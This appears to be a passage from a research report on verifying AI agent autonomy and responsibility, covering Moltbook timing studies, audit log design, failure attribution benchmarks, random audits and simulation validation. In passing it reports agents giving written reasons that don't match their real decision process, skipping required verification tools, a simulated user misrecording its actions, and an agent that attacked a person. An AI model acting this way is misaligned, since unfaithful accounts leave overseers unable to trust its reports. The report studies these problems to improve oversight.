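A later study, *Manufactured Authenticity* (Long and Huang, 2026), borrowed Li's idea but used more careful terms. It examined nearly a million cryptocurrency tokens and treated regular timing as one sign of "automation-consistent behavior". Long and Huang note that their records identify the digital wallets that created the tokens, but not the people, organisations or agents behind them.

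### Regular but steered by people

Owners can also influence agents in ways that posting times don't reveal. *When Agents Talk* describes the text files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality, topics and posting rules. An owner who rewrites these files every evening is heavily involved, even if the agent posts every four hours.

Some owners make such changes often. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, interviewed 11 owners of Moltbook agents and surveyed 53, choosing agents that ran on a regular schedule. These are roughly the accounts that a timing method should classify as autonomous. Fifty of the 53 surveyed owners had changed their agent's setup, and 35 made changes at least once a week. One interviewed owner had first told his agent to focus on affordable food, then broadened its focus to finance when he noticed it "always responding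 to the same stuff".

Other owners were much less involved. One told Lai and colleagues that he hardly cared what his agent posted, as long as the posts gained approval points on the site and nobody flagged them as spam. Researchers can tell these two owners apart by interviewing them, but probably not by looking at post times. The survey can't show how common each kind of owner is across Moltbook, because it covered only agents whose posts stood out from the rest, and fewer than one in five of the owners contacted gave a usable answer. Owners may also misremember or flatter themselves, so their accounts are most useful alongside records of what they changed and when.

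### Recognising agents from their web traffic

A website that an agent visits can observe far more than the times of its posts. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a test site that recorded four kinds of evidence:

- the timing of requests;
- how the visitor's software set up an encrypted connection;
- the technical headers sent with each request;
- mouse movements, key presses and scrolling on the page.

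One study sent six web agents, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, through a website 30 times each and compared them with 30 people and three conventional web crawlers.

Each agent left recognisable traces. In 89% of its requests, the open-source agent Browser Use sent combinations of headers that no real browser would produce. Skyvern filled in text boxes without pressing any keys. Claude and Gemini had almost identical connections and headers, but differed from each other in how they moved the mouse and typed. A classifier that used mouse and keyboard behaviour identified every agent and every person correctly.

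Identifications based on timing alone were correct 85.7% of the time. They were worst for people, scoring only 0.54 on a scale where 1 means no missed or false identifications. The timing data also count against Li's assumption. Claude's requests were fast and consistent, while ChatGPT's came in bursts separated by long pauses. Both agents had received the same instructions, so the difference in regularity came from the systems themselves.

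The perfect score may not carry over to ordinary websites. With 30 people and no errors, the true rate of mistaking people for agents could be as high as about 10%. All 30 used the researchers' own laptop, so the connection data may partly identify that laptop. The agents followed one set of instructions on one site, and Kang and colleagues didn't test new versions of the agents or agents that deliberately imitate people. They found that a website could start sorting visitors early, with a combined score above 0.6 after three requests.

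Even a perfect classifier of this kind would identify only the software, not who directed it. In the experiment, a person had written the instructions for all 180 agent visits, including which seven pages to open and in what order. The classifier would output "Claude" whether a person or another agent had chosen the pages. On Moltbook, this method might catch a person typing posts into a browser while pretending to be an agent, but it couldn't detect an owner who told a real agent what to write.

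### What would settle authorship

To tell whether a person prompted a particular Moltbook post, an investigator needs to know what happened on the owner's side just before it appeared. The owner's OpenClaw logs could show whether the heartbeat or a message from the owner started the session. Moltbook's records could show which key was used to send the post, but while the keys were exposed, a valid key didn't prove who had used it. The software would provide stronger evidence if it attached a cryptographic signature to every human message and timer signal as it arrived. An investigator could then check where each recorded instruction came from and whether anyone had altered it since, although any instruction that bypassed the recording would still be missing.

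These records could settle individual cases. To find out whether a timing method works in general, researchers need trials in which they know which posts people prompted. Li acknowledges having no such known cases and recommends running such trials. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) came close to providing one. Its researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook for a week, with a session scheduled every 20 minutes. Each agent completed only about 400 of the 504 possible sessions. When a session hit a technical limit, the researchers restarted it by hand, sometimes at a different frequency. They therefore knew the agents' instructions and schedule, and knew that people had disturbed the timing without telling the agents what to write. A full trial would add agents that people prompted for particular posts and check whether the ratio distinguishes the two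 groups.

The results could greatly change the estimate for Moltbook. Suppose a trial found that the method correctly flags 90% of human-prompted accounts and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Correcting Li's 54.8% for these errors would give a true share of human-prompted accounts of about 56%. If the method instead wrongly flagged 50% of the others, perhaps because of outages and retries, the true share would be about 12%.

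## What can a log prove about who was responsible?

People who studied Moltbook from outside had to guess what happened on an owner's computer before an agent posted. A company that runs its own agents can look this up if its logs record enough to trace an outcome to its causes.

### What a trace needs to contain

| Item | What the trace records | What an investigator can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
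| Identity | Which agent acted, with which model and settings, and who operates it | Whether two entries under one name came from the same agent |
| Inputs and outputs | What each agent received as well as what it produced, including tool results | Whether an agent made a mistake or passed one on |
| Causal links | Which earlier messages and results led to each step | Whether a warning ever reached the agent that made the decision |
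| Policy versions | The exact rules in force at the time | Whether an agent broke a rule or followed one that has since changed |
| Human inputs | Every instruction, approval and correction, and who gave it | Whether a person or another agent authorised an action |
| Protection against editing | Evidence that would expose a changed or deleted entry | Whether the record is still the original |

*KYA* (2026), a design for tracking agents' identities and actions, protects its log by chaining the entries together. In such a chain, software computes a short code from each entry, the previous entry's code and a secret key. If someone without the key edits entry 40, the entry no longer matches its code. But anyone with the key can recompute every code from entry 40 onwards, so a company that keeps its own key can change its log without breaking the chain. To detect this, an outsider would need a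 copy, made before the edit, of the code for entry 40 or any later entry.

*TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025), a review of risk management for agents, suggests storing logs on a blockchain or another ledger that nobody can alter. That would preserve false entries along with true ones and couldn't restore missing entries. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, point out that software often writes audit entries with a delay, so a crash just after an action can destroy the evidence of it. *JustAct* (2025), a framework for agents that belong to different organisations, prevents one kind of false entry by stopping participants from creating messages in each other's names.

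Timestamps are a poor substitute for causal links. Clocks on different machines can disagree, as Nguyen and colleagues note, so an effect can appear to come before its cause. Even with perfect clocks, the order of two steps doesn't prove that one led to the other.

Some systems do record the links. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes software for long-running agents that logs every model call, tool call, safety check and delegation in a tree, where each entry is attached to the step that started it. Brady says any decision can be reconstructed from this log. The evidence comes from one installation with one operator over 23 days, and Brady calls it anecdotal. All the agents belonged to the same system, so the deployment didn't test whether investigators could join records from agents run by different organisations.

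### Four complete logs without a complete account

Nguyen and colleagues use an invented mortgage application to show what happens when the links are missing. John Smith asks a lender for $340,000, and four agents handle his application in turn.

| Agent | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Credit assessment | Credit score of 738; debt payments take 32% of his stated income |
| Income verification | Income of $118,000 a year; debt payments take 35.3% of it |
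| Property valuation | The house is worth $398,000, so the loan is 85.4% of its value |
| Underwriting | Approves the loan, with conditions such as mortgage insurance |

Each of the four agents logs its reasoning, its confidence, the policies it checked and its results in its own database. Each log is complete on its own.

Six months later, a regulator asks why the lender approved the loan. The investigator can use the application number to put the four records side by side, but nothing in them shows how one finding affected the next. For example, the share of income that went to debt rose from 32% to 35.3% between the first two agents. If both agents used the same debts, Smith must have stated an income of about $130,000, which is $12,000 more than the second agent could verify. The investigator can't tell whether any agent noticed the discrepancy, whether it affected the approval, or whether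 a person granted an exception.

In the scenario, reconstructing each decision takes 4.5 hours instead of half an hour, so a sample of 500 applications takes 2,250 hours instead of 250. These figures are illustrative, but *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) reports a similar problem in a working financial system. None of the agent frameworks there produced a record of each decision that a lender could use, without further work, to explain a refusal to a customer. Records of each agent's calls to its model weren't enough to show which documents had contributed to an outcome, so the lender's engineers had to record the messages between agents.

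A simple improvement would be for every entry to list the earlier entries the agent relied on. The software should fill in this list from the messages the agent received, because the agent itself could name documents that had no effect on its decision. Even then, the list would prove only that the agent received the information, not that it used it.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

Even with a well-linked trace, someone has to work out which step went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* tested whether AI could do this, using Who&When, a new collection of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts read the logs and labelled each run's decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. This took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run. The definition assumes that later steps would adjust correctly to the fix,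 which a real rerun might not confirm.

The paper tried three ways of using a language model to find the same errors:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log, then names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step is left.

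The best results from 2025, now out of date, were 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step. The newest results come from *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, November 2026). Its method works backwards from the final result, following hand-offs between agents and distinctive numbers or phrases that reappear. The model then reads the steps this identifies in detail, along with a brief overview of the whole run.

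*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a trace's contents matter for finding the cause of a failure. The logs in Who&When include what agents produced but not what they received, and Chen and colleagues judged that developers couldn't reliably find the cause from these logs in at least 21% of cases. They built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs with each agent's inputs, outputs, settings and tool results.

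| Test | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best results in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | CoLFA | 66.3% | 46.7% |
| LongRCA, 1,140 longer runs | CoLFA | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| TraceElephant | Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant | Full traces | 66% | 30% |
| TraceElephant | Full traces and reruns | 67% | 33% |

Part of the improvement on Who&When comes from better models. When Luo and colleagues repeated the old all-at-once method with Claude Sonnet 5.5, it found the right step in 28% of runs, compared with 46% for CoLFA with the same model. Their conditions were also easier, because they gave the model the correct answer to the question the agents had failed to answer, while the 2025 figures average results with and without that help.

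Long runs remain difficult. On LongRCA, where runs average 156 steps, CoLFA's answers were off by an average of 35 steps and came within five steps of the labelled error only 36% of the time. The models didn't have the correct answers for these runs, so length may not be the only reason for the lower scores. The links between agents helped here too, as the same model's step accuracy fell from 23.6% to 19.3% when it had the full text of every step but no guidance from hand-offs.

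Full traces raised step accuracy from 17% to 30% on TraceElephant. Chen and colleagues describe this 13-percentage-point gain as a 76% improvement, which is relative to the 17% baseline. Rerunning the system from a suspected step added only three more points, although a rerun is the most direct test of whether correcting that step would have prevented the failure. Reruns are also often impossible after deployment, because the earlier state, such as a customer's inbox before an email arrived, can't be restored.

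*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can name the right agent but the wrong step, because an agent may act many times in a run. A developer who relied on that wrong explanation could change an instruction that had worked.

### When several answers are reasonable

The accuracy figures above assume that each failure has one right answer, but not all the tests define that answer the same way. Suppose the third worker's job in the report-writing run included checking the date of every table. Under the definition in Who&When, the decisive error could be the second worker's download of the outdated table, because it came first. Under the definition that Chen and colleagues use, the decisive error is the third worker's failure to check the date, because the run was still recoverable until then. If different companies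 ran these two workers, the choice of definition would determine which company was blamed.

Experts also disagree when nobody imposes a rule. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently reviewed 289 logs and marked every step they thought had caused a failure. They differed in up to about 60% of cases. Experts can disagree because they expect the agents to take different approaches. In one of the paper's examples, an analyst who expects the agents to search the web first will blame a different step from one who thinks they could reasonably start by writing code.

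Annotators disagreed in the other datasets too. The experts who labeled Who&When were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels. Chen and colleagues measured agreement between their annotators at 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both teams then discussed the difficult cases until they reached a consensus, which gave each run a single label. A reader who sees only that label can't tell whether the experts agreed from the start.

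In and colleagues argue that language models seemed bad at finding causes mainly because earlier tests accepted only one answer and marked other reasonable ones as wrong. When they asked models several times and accepted any answer an expert had given, the models matched the experts well. The criticism of single-answer tests is convincing, but the higher scores are less impressive than they seem, since extra attempts and extra acceptable answers both make a match more likely. The scores don't show that a company could rely on one answer from one attempt.

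Researchers haven't settled on a replacement. *ASCon* (2026) allows several agents to be at fault in the same run, each with its own set of faulty steps. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, which came out two months later, still keeps only the earliest decisive error.

A claim that a system identifies "the" responsible agent is therefore doubtful, because the best recent methods name the wrong agent in about a third of runs even by the test's own standard, and someone else could reasonably choose another standard. The claim would be more credible if it came with the rule for assigning blame, a list of the other plausible steps and the system's accuracy on runs of similar length. It would also help to report how many experts independently chose each step, as In and colleagues do. A step that all three experts marked is much stronger evidence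 than a step that only one marked.

### Auditing actions at random

Failure attribution begins after something has gone wrong. An audit can check whether a company's traces are usable before then. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, proposes one as part of AAM/5C, a model for company IT systems in which agents suggest actions and separate software authorises them. It has three steps:

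1. Fix the sample size in advance, then draw that many autonomous acts at random. One might be the restart of a payment service.
2. Collect each act's trace, including the messages between agents, the information they had, their written reasoning and proof of authorisation.
3. Ask an operator who didn't follow the events to explain, from the trace alone, why the agent acted, which options it rejected and which policy allowed the act.

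Goujon has not run the audit, and the book reports no measurements and leaves the tests to future work. For a public claim, an auditor from outside the company would be better, because an outsider can't fill gaps in the trace with knowledge of how the business usually works.

The system passes if the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the share of acts the operator can explain is above 85%. The smallest sample that can pass is 22 acts, and the operator must explain all of them. In a sample of 300, explaining 268 is enough, so a system could pass with 32 unexplained acts. A company whose system passes should therefore publish the number of unexplained acts and describe them.

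An auditor who samples acts from the agents' own log cannot find any act missing from it. Goujon proposes a separate check that compares the log with records from the systems the agents acted on. For example, an auditor could compare a bank's list of transfers with the agents' log, and a single transfer missing from the log would disprove a claim that it is complete. The auditor could also draw the sample from the bank's list.

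If the operator can explain every act in the sample, there may still be failures elsewhere. Let *p* be the true share of acts that nobody could explain. The chance of finding none in *n* independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With 300 acts and no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. To get the limit down to 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 acts without a failure.

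This calculation doesn't work if the auditor picks a few runs and reads everything in them, because acts from the same run aren't independent. Suppose the 300 acts come from ten runs of 30 acts each. If a wrong setting would spoil the log for a whole run, those 300 acts are worth only ten independent observations, and the failure rate could be as high as 26%. Most cases fall somewhere in between. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is:

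n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of acts from each run, and ρ measures how similar acts in the same run are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than acts from different runs, and 1 if they are identical. If ρ is 0.1, the 300 acts provide as much information as about 77 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to about 4%.

Auditors can avoid this problem by sampling individual acts at random from the whole period. A random sample of 300 acts from a year's records supports the 1% limit for that year, even if a few come from the same run. Predicting next year's failure rate is harder, because the company may change its models or its logging software.

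### From a trace to someone who must answer

In Goujon's audit, the operator relies partly on the agent's written reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a model may write a plausible explanation that doesn't match the process behind its decision, and that other agents may then treat this explanation as fact. They describe this as a documented phenomenon but don't test it themselves. For example, a lending agent could write that it refused an application because of a low credit score when it had refused because of the applicant's postcode. The auditor would find a clear reason in the trace and count the decision as explained.

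A better test of the postcode's influence would be to change only the postcode and rerun the decision several times, because a model's answers can vary. If refusals became approvals, the written reason was at best incomplete. This test requires a working copy of the agent, so someone who has only the log can't do it.

Proving that a decision followed a rule is easier than proving why a model made it. In *JustAct*, agents generally keep their reasoning private, but they must justify each action with statements that all observers can check against the agreed policies. *Pramana* (2026), a protocol for verifying agents' claims, has an insurance agent cite the exact version of the rule behind each decision, so that an examiner can check the citation against the stored rule. *Pramana* leaves it to the regulator to judge whether the rule itself is justified. A log can show that an agent correctly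 applied an unfair rule, but the people who wrote or approved the rule should have to defend it.

Detailed audit logs don't always make it possible to determine who was responsible, although *TRiSM for Agentic AI* claims that they do. Scott Shambaugh had a detailed record of the agent that attacked him but not its operator's name. In the mortgage example, the lender must clearly answer for the decision even though the investigator can't fully reconstruct it. The lender faces an 11-month examination instead of a three-month one, then two years of quarterly reports.

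One proposed solution is to give every agent an identifier. *KYA* does this within an organisation by giving users, agents and automated accounts separate identities. In its example of a bank with four lending agents, an investigator can tell whether the human underwriter, an agent or an overnight program took an action. But the investigator can trace the identifier to an accountable party only because the bank runs the agents and a regulator already supervises the bank.

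On the open internet, an identifier would need a register that links it to a person or organisation. If someone had verified the operator's name before the agent could publish anything, Shambaugh might have been able to hold the operator to account. The register wouldn't have to be public, as long as an injured person could get the name through a court or regulator. That would protect operators' privacy but make complaints slower and more expensive.

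Registration would also have to handle stolen credentials and delegation. After a leak like Moltbook's, a registered operator might have to answer for a message someone else sent. When one agent starts another, the new agent needs an identifier that traces back to the same operator. If a planner delegates a task to another company's agent, the record needs to identify both operators and include the planner's request.

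The registered operator may not be the person most at fault. A customer may have turned off an approval step, a developer may have supplied a faulty tool, or a manager may have set a rule that made the harm likely. A register would still give the injured person someone to question first. John Smith, for example, would know to complain to his lender even if the mistake came from another company's valuation agent. The two companies could argue separately over who should pay.

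## How can claims made from a simulation be checked independently?

An auditor can compare a lender's log with bank records that the lender doesn't control. A simulation usually has no such outside record, because one team writes the agents, the world they act in and the software that logs them. If the team reports that its agents ran a simulated company alone and left a full record of their decisions, it is making several claims.

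### Four claims and the evidence for each

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The agents acted without people | A list of every human act during the runs, including restarts and manual fixes | A trace with no approvals in it |
| The log is complete | A match with records kept outside the agents' software, and recovery of events that a tester planted | A log with no visible gaps |
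| The log identifies responsibility | Readers who don't know the answers trace planted faults to the right source | An agent's name beside every step |
| The same would hold in real use | Matched trials in the simulation and in deployment | A simulated world that looks realistic |

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. For example, a run that involves no people may have a log with half its messages missing, and a researcher may rewrite the plan halfway through a run that is logged in full.

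Teams can struggle to confirm that they have found everything relevant, even in their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that missed a relevant set, which the company found only later, while assembling material for METR.

A good result is also weak evidence about how the agents reached it. *One Step at a Time* (2026) tested agents that were supposed to follow a written procedure. On one set of tasks modelled on banks' customer identity checks, 31 to 49% of the correct answers came from runs in which the agent used none of the required verification tools. A tester who looked only at the answers would have counted these runs as successes.

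### Who made the plans in AIvilization?

*AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated society whose agents study, work, trade and manufacture goods. Each agent's planner, a language model, proposes a list of actions. A component called the Action Simulator then tests the list against the world's rules and repairs it, for example by adding a meal before a long shift.

Fan and colleagues audited 10,149 of these planning episodes in controlled tests, where each agent received one long-term goal.

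| Goal | Lists changed | Planner's actions kept | Median length of approved list, relative to the proposal | Approved actions completed before a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-tech production while staying healthy | 97.1% | 75.8% | 3.1 times | 47.0% |
| Wealth and education | 98.1% | 70.7% | 2.5 times | 65.8% |
| Trying many different actions | 90.6% | 77.7% | 1.6 times | 73.7% |
| Making chips efficiently | 100.0% | 40.3% | 5.6 times | 36.6% |

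No person edited the lists of actions, so the autonomy share is 100% if each episode is a unit of work. But the planner's list went ahead unchanged in fewer than one episode in ten. When the goal was to make chips, the planner's proposal of ten actions typically became a list of about 56, and only about four of those were the planner's own. Typically, about 20 of the 56 were completed before the software discarded the rest or made a new plan.

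Fan and colleagues argue that the repairs mostly preserved the planner's intent. In the first task, the repairs kept 95% of the types of work, production, trade and study that the planner chose. Many of the added actions were steps like walking to the right place, which a planner could reasonably leave out. These results support a claim that the whole system worked without people, but not that the language model could have worked alone, because much of the detailed planning came from rules that the developers wrote in advance.

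The repairs also make it harder to predict real use. The Action Simulator checks plans against the same rules that the simulated world enforces, but an agent in a real factory would not have an exact copy of the rules. Even with these checks, approved plans often failed because other agents changed prices and supplies in the meantime.

AIvilization also has a public version, which opened in August 2025. Its users can set an agent's long-term goal, give it short commands or chat with it. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the agents are not "sealed autonomous entities". A count of human messages would understate people's influence, because a goal set by a user stays in the agent's memory and can shape its choices days later.

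The controlled results come from 80 agents per version of the software. The paper leaves to future work any repetition with new random seeds, the numbers that fix a simulation's random choices. If 80 agents trade in one market, a single odd price can affect them all, so their results are weaker evidence than 80 separate runs would be.

### A factory that can be replayed

*Factory-simulator* (2026) describes a simulated factory managed by three agents: a planner, a buyer and a reviewer. The four final runs covered 159 production periods and used 483 model responses, three per period plus six extra revisions. Anyone with the records can replay the agents' actions and get the same outcomes without calling a model again. Checks of materials and money found no discrepancies.

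A successful replay is good evidence that the log contains every action needed to compute the results. It can't show whether the agents would make the same decisions again, because it repeats their recorded choices. It also can't show work that people did between attempts, such as rewriting instructions after a bad run. *Factory-simulator* helps with this by keeping its earlier attempts in a supplement, so readers can see that the four final runs weren't the only ones.

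### How simulated people affect results

Many simulations use a language model to play the customers, workers or supervisors. A simulated supervisor may be more patient than a real one, or may give away the right answer. Simulated people may also be too alike. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) compared models with human participants in operations-management experiments and found that the models predicted effects but not the distribution of people's responses. For example, simulated reviewers might become less careful when rushed, as people do, but never include a reviewer who approves everything, even if one in twenty real reviewers would.

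*REALCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to control for this in a test of coding agents. Each of the 101 tasks has two modes. In one, the agent gets complete instructions and works alone. In the other, a simulated user gradually reveals the requirements, changes some of them and decides whether to authorise risky actions.

The simulated user is an AI agent with a script. It must deliver certain test messages word for word. It may not hint at the behaviour under test, because a user who asks "can you double-check that?" does part of the tested agent's job. It also may not approve any choice that the script doesn't cover, because the tested agent would treat the approval as permission.

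The simulated user records each message in a log that it may add to but not change. A separate program checks some of these entries against the messages, because the simulated user sometimes records that it has passed on information when it hasn't.

A second AI model then reads the script, the conversation and the state of the computer, and judges the agent and the simulated user separately. It found no harmful departure from the script in 98.0% of the audited runs. This measure is fairly lenient because it counts a departure only if the simulated user caused it and it damaged the run. The rates for four representative models ranged from 94.9 to 98.0% on a stricter measure, which was whether the simulated user had followed the script.

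The judge was Claude Opus 4.8, which was also one of the models under test, so the audit would be more convincing if people also checked a random sample. Even a perfect score would show only that the simulated user followed its script, not that it behaved like a real person.

The user's presence seemed to matter a great deal. With one of the three coding tools tested, average success was almost the same in both modes (47.4% alone and 46.8% with the user), but 17.9% of matched runs changed from failure to success and 18.5% changed from success to failure. Some of these changes would probably have happened anyway, because an agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. Comparing two sets of runs in the same mode would show how many.

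### Checking a simulated city against known facts

*Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) simulates part of a real experiment. In October 2026, Ahmed and Khalil had the model GPT-6.1 Sol manage two workers in Cairo by chat. It had five shifts and a budget of 7,000 Egyptian pounds to produce as many USB desk lamps as possible, and it produced two. Ahmed and Khalil then simulated the first two shifts, with one language model playing the workers, the shops and the rest of the city.

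A model that invents a city gives it different details in different trials. In one early trial, the simulated workers couldn't find the delivery address, so 14 finished lamps never arrived, but in another they found it easily. Ahmed and Khalil therefore wrote a file of facts to constrain the model. Anything the real workers had observed, such as a shop's five folding stands, is the same in every trial. Facts nobody observed, such as another shop's stock, come from a range of plausible values and vary with the random seed.

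When the model chose the workers' mistakes, they were also too minor. All nine were late reports or detours of a few minutes. A separate program now decides at random when a worker makes a mistake and what kind, based on rates counted in the real chats.

To check the result, Ahmed and Khalil had another AI model audit each trial for errors that might have changed the number of lamps. It rated seven of the final ten trials fair, two mostly fair and one partly fair. The researchers reviewed four audits by hand and agreed with three of the verdicts, but judged only 13 of the 19 findings fully correct.

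Second, they compared how often eight kinds of setback occurred in the simulation and in Cairo. For six of the eight, the 90% intervals overlapped. This overlap is only limited support for the simulation, because some of the real rates rest on very few cases. For example, technicians in Cairo missed a promised time in three of five cases, which gives an interval from 27% to 85%, so a wide range of simulated rates would overlap with it.

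The comparison still exposed a mistake that the audits couldn't. The simulated technicians who did the wiring kept all 20 of their promised times, because the facts file described only one technician, across the city, as ever being late. Each technician behaved as the file specified, so an auditor who compared the trial with the file had nothing to flag. Ahmed and Khalil estimate that realistic delays would have lowered the result of each trial where the agent had a page of advice by between 0.04 and 2.3 lamps, depending on how long the delays lasted.

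Sol delivered an average of 9.2 lamps with that page of advice and 1.0 without it. Ahmed and Khalil released the task, code, trials, audits and a redacted record of the Cairo project, so outsiders can check these numbers. They say they have no evidence that scores in the simulation predict performance with real workers. They revised the simulator over many rounds using the same five seeds, so it may fit those seeds better than others.

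*Memphis* also shows how a simulation can distort a claim about autonomy. The real project needed two people for 19 hours each. In the simulation, a model plays both people, so a literal count of human work would give an autonomy share of 100% for a job that depends on human labour.

### When a simulated success survives in a real home

*SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a test that passes in simulation also passes in reality. The researchers sent the same commands to a simulated smart home and a real one, then compared the results. They used a camera to check the real lights, but counted its evidence only if they had first confirmed that it could tell on from off. Otherwise they gave the trial no verdict, so that missing evidence wouldn't be counted as agreement.

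Their main measure is the false clearance risk:

FCR = P(fails in the real home | passed in the simulation)

The simulator passed all 240 light trials used to calibrate the method. The real results depended on what the researchers checked and when.

| What they checked in the real home | Failures | FCR |
|---|---|---|
| Completion, at the moment set for the check | 240 of 240 | 100% |
| The state that the software reported | 20 of 240 | 8.3% |
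| The light that the camera saw | 42 of 240 | 17.5% |
| The final state, once everything had settled | 0 of 240 | 0% |

The 42 failures that the camera caught lasted less than a second. A homeowner might not care, but in a multi-agent system another agent could read the state in that moment and act on it. Anyone who claims that a simulation "matches reality" should therefore specify which property they checked and when.

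Zhan and colleagues also tested whether they could predict the failures. They fixed six prediction methods in advance and locked the files with codes that would reveal any later change. They then tested the methods on an arrangement missing from the physical calibration data, in which a door sensor switched on a lamp. The passes in this test came from the home's real software connected to virtual devices, not from the simulator.

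Each forecast was scored by its squared error, known as the Brier score, and a lower average is better. If a method forecasts a 20% risk that a trial will fail and the trial fails, the score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If the trial passes, the score is 0.04.

| Prediction method | First test (36 trials) | Second test (96 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the pass, and assume a 1% risk | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Past failure rate for the arrangement and time of check | 0.162 | 0.200 |
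| Past delays for each device and action | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| SimVerity's risk profile | 0.111 | 0.088 |

The researchers had registered one main criterion for the second test, that SimVerity should beat the method in the second row. It did in all eight sessions. But the simpler method based on each device's delays beat SimVerity in seven of the eight. Zhan and colleagues suggest that this simpler method does best when conditions stay constant, as they did behind controlled curtains, and that SimVerity may perform better when the light changes. They haven't yet tested that explanation.

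A second simulator was no help as a check on the first. Their results matched on every case both could evaluate, and both missed the same physical failures. Agreement between simulators is therefore poor evidence for a claim if they share the same simplifications.

The 17.5% figure applies to one home. In an office and a second home, the study found no false clearances in the reported or final states, because the devices there reported a change only after confirming it. Camera footage from those sites couldn't be used to judge events shorter than a second. The study covers lights rather than business decisions, so its method is more likely than its numbers to carry over to simulated companies.

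### A validation procedure

A team that wants outsiders to believe its simulation could take these steps in order:

1. Fix the unit of work, the definition of human involvement, the number of runs and the rule for excluding runs. Give a dated copy to someone outside the team.
2. Release the raw traces, code, instructions, settings and exact model versions, including those for failed and abandoned runs.
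3. Rerun the simulation with new random seeds, several times per seed.
4. Plant known faults and known human interventions, and measure how many a reader can recover from the log.
5. Have independent labellers recode a random sample without seeing the original labels, and report how often they agree.
6. Test scenarios that nobody used while developing the simulation.
7. Compare matched cases in a deployment, using records from outside the agents' software.

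The first step is to choose the unit before seeing any results, because a team that has seen them can pick the unit that gives the highest share. Before the final round, Ahmed and Khalil set conditions for accepting their simulator. This is better than judging it afterwards, but they had tightened those conditions during development.

Step 3 includes several runs per seed because a language model can act differently each time it runs on the same seed. When Claude Opus 5.5 tried the lamp task without advice, three times on each seed, differences between runs on the same seed accounted for 88% of the variation in its results. With one run per seed, a lucky attempt could be mistaken for a real difference between models.

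In step 5, the percentage of matching labels can be misleading if human involvement is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two labellers each mark 20 of 1,000 actions as involving a person, but they have only five of these in common. They agree on 970 actions, or 97%. Chance alone would produce about 96% agreement (0.98² + 0.02²), so κ is only about 0.23. In *Memphis*, two AI raters who classified the agents' failures agreed on 107 of 120 labels, with a κ of 0.78. They agreed less with the researchers' labels, with κ values of 0.65 and 0.50, because the researchers had marked fewer failures.

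The last two steps address the claim about real use. A company with no deployment can't complete step 7, and should say that its results apply only to the simulation. Zhu and Cai similarly argue that a single completed run can show that something is feasible but provides little evidence about how often rare failures occur.

### A planted-fault test with numbers

Suppose a team reports that its simulated company completed 50 runs with a complete log and no human intervention. A tester runs the same software another 100 times, planting one event in each of 80 runs and leaving the other 20 alone to measure false alarms. Someone who doesn't know which runs contain a planted event then reads the logs.

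| Planted event | Number planted | Visible in the log | Traced to the right source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool returns false data | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| A message changes on its way between two agents | 20 | 12 | 7 |
| A person approves a step on screen | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A person edits a shared file directly | 20 | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 80 | 58 | 46 |

The log captured 58 of the 80 planted events, or about 73%. That rate depends on which events the tester planted. If the tester had planted only false data and on-screen approvals, the log would have captured all of them, so the results for each type of event are more informative than the total.

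The direct edits matter most for the claim that nobody intervened, because the log captured only 30% of them. If people made *n* such edits during the original 50 runs, and the log missed each one independently, the chance that it missed them all is 0.7ⁿ. For five edits this chance is 17%, so an empty record is compatible with five interventions. The chance falls below 5% only at nine edits or more.

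Even that is uncertain because the 30% comes from just 20 edits. The true capture rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. At 12%, it would take 24 edits before the chance of missing them all fell below 5%.

The last column of the table tests the claim about responsibility. The reader found 12 of the altered messages but traced only seven to the right place, perhaps blaming the agent that received the false information for the other five. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, adds the goal of tracing a fault forward to every decision it affected. If three trades were based on a false price, for example, a reviewer would need to find all three as well as the source of the price. The survey also recommends treating an agent's own account of events as a claim to test.

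A developer who knew which types of events were coming could improve the logging only for those. The tester should therefore keep the types secret until the runs are over, and include some that resemble past failures.

### What outsiders are allowed to see

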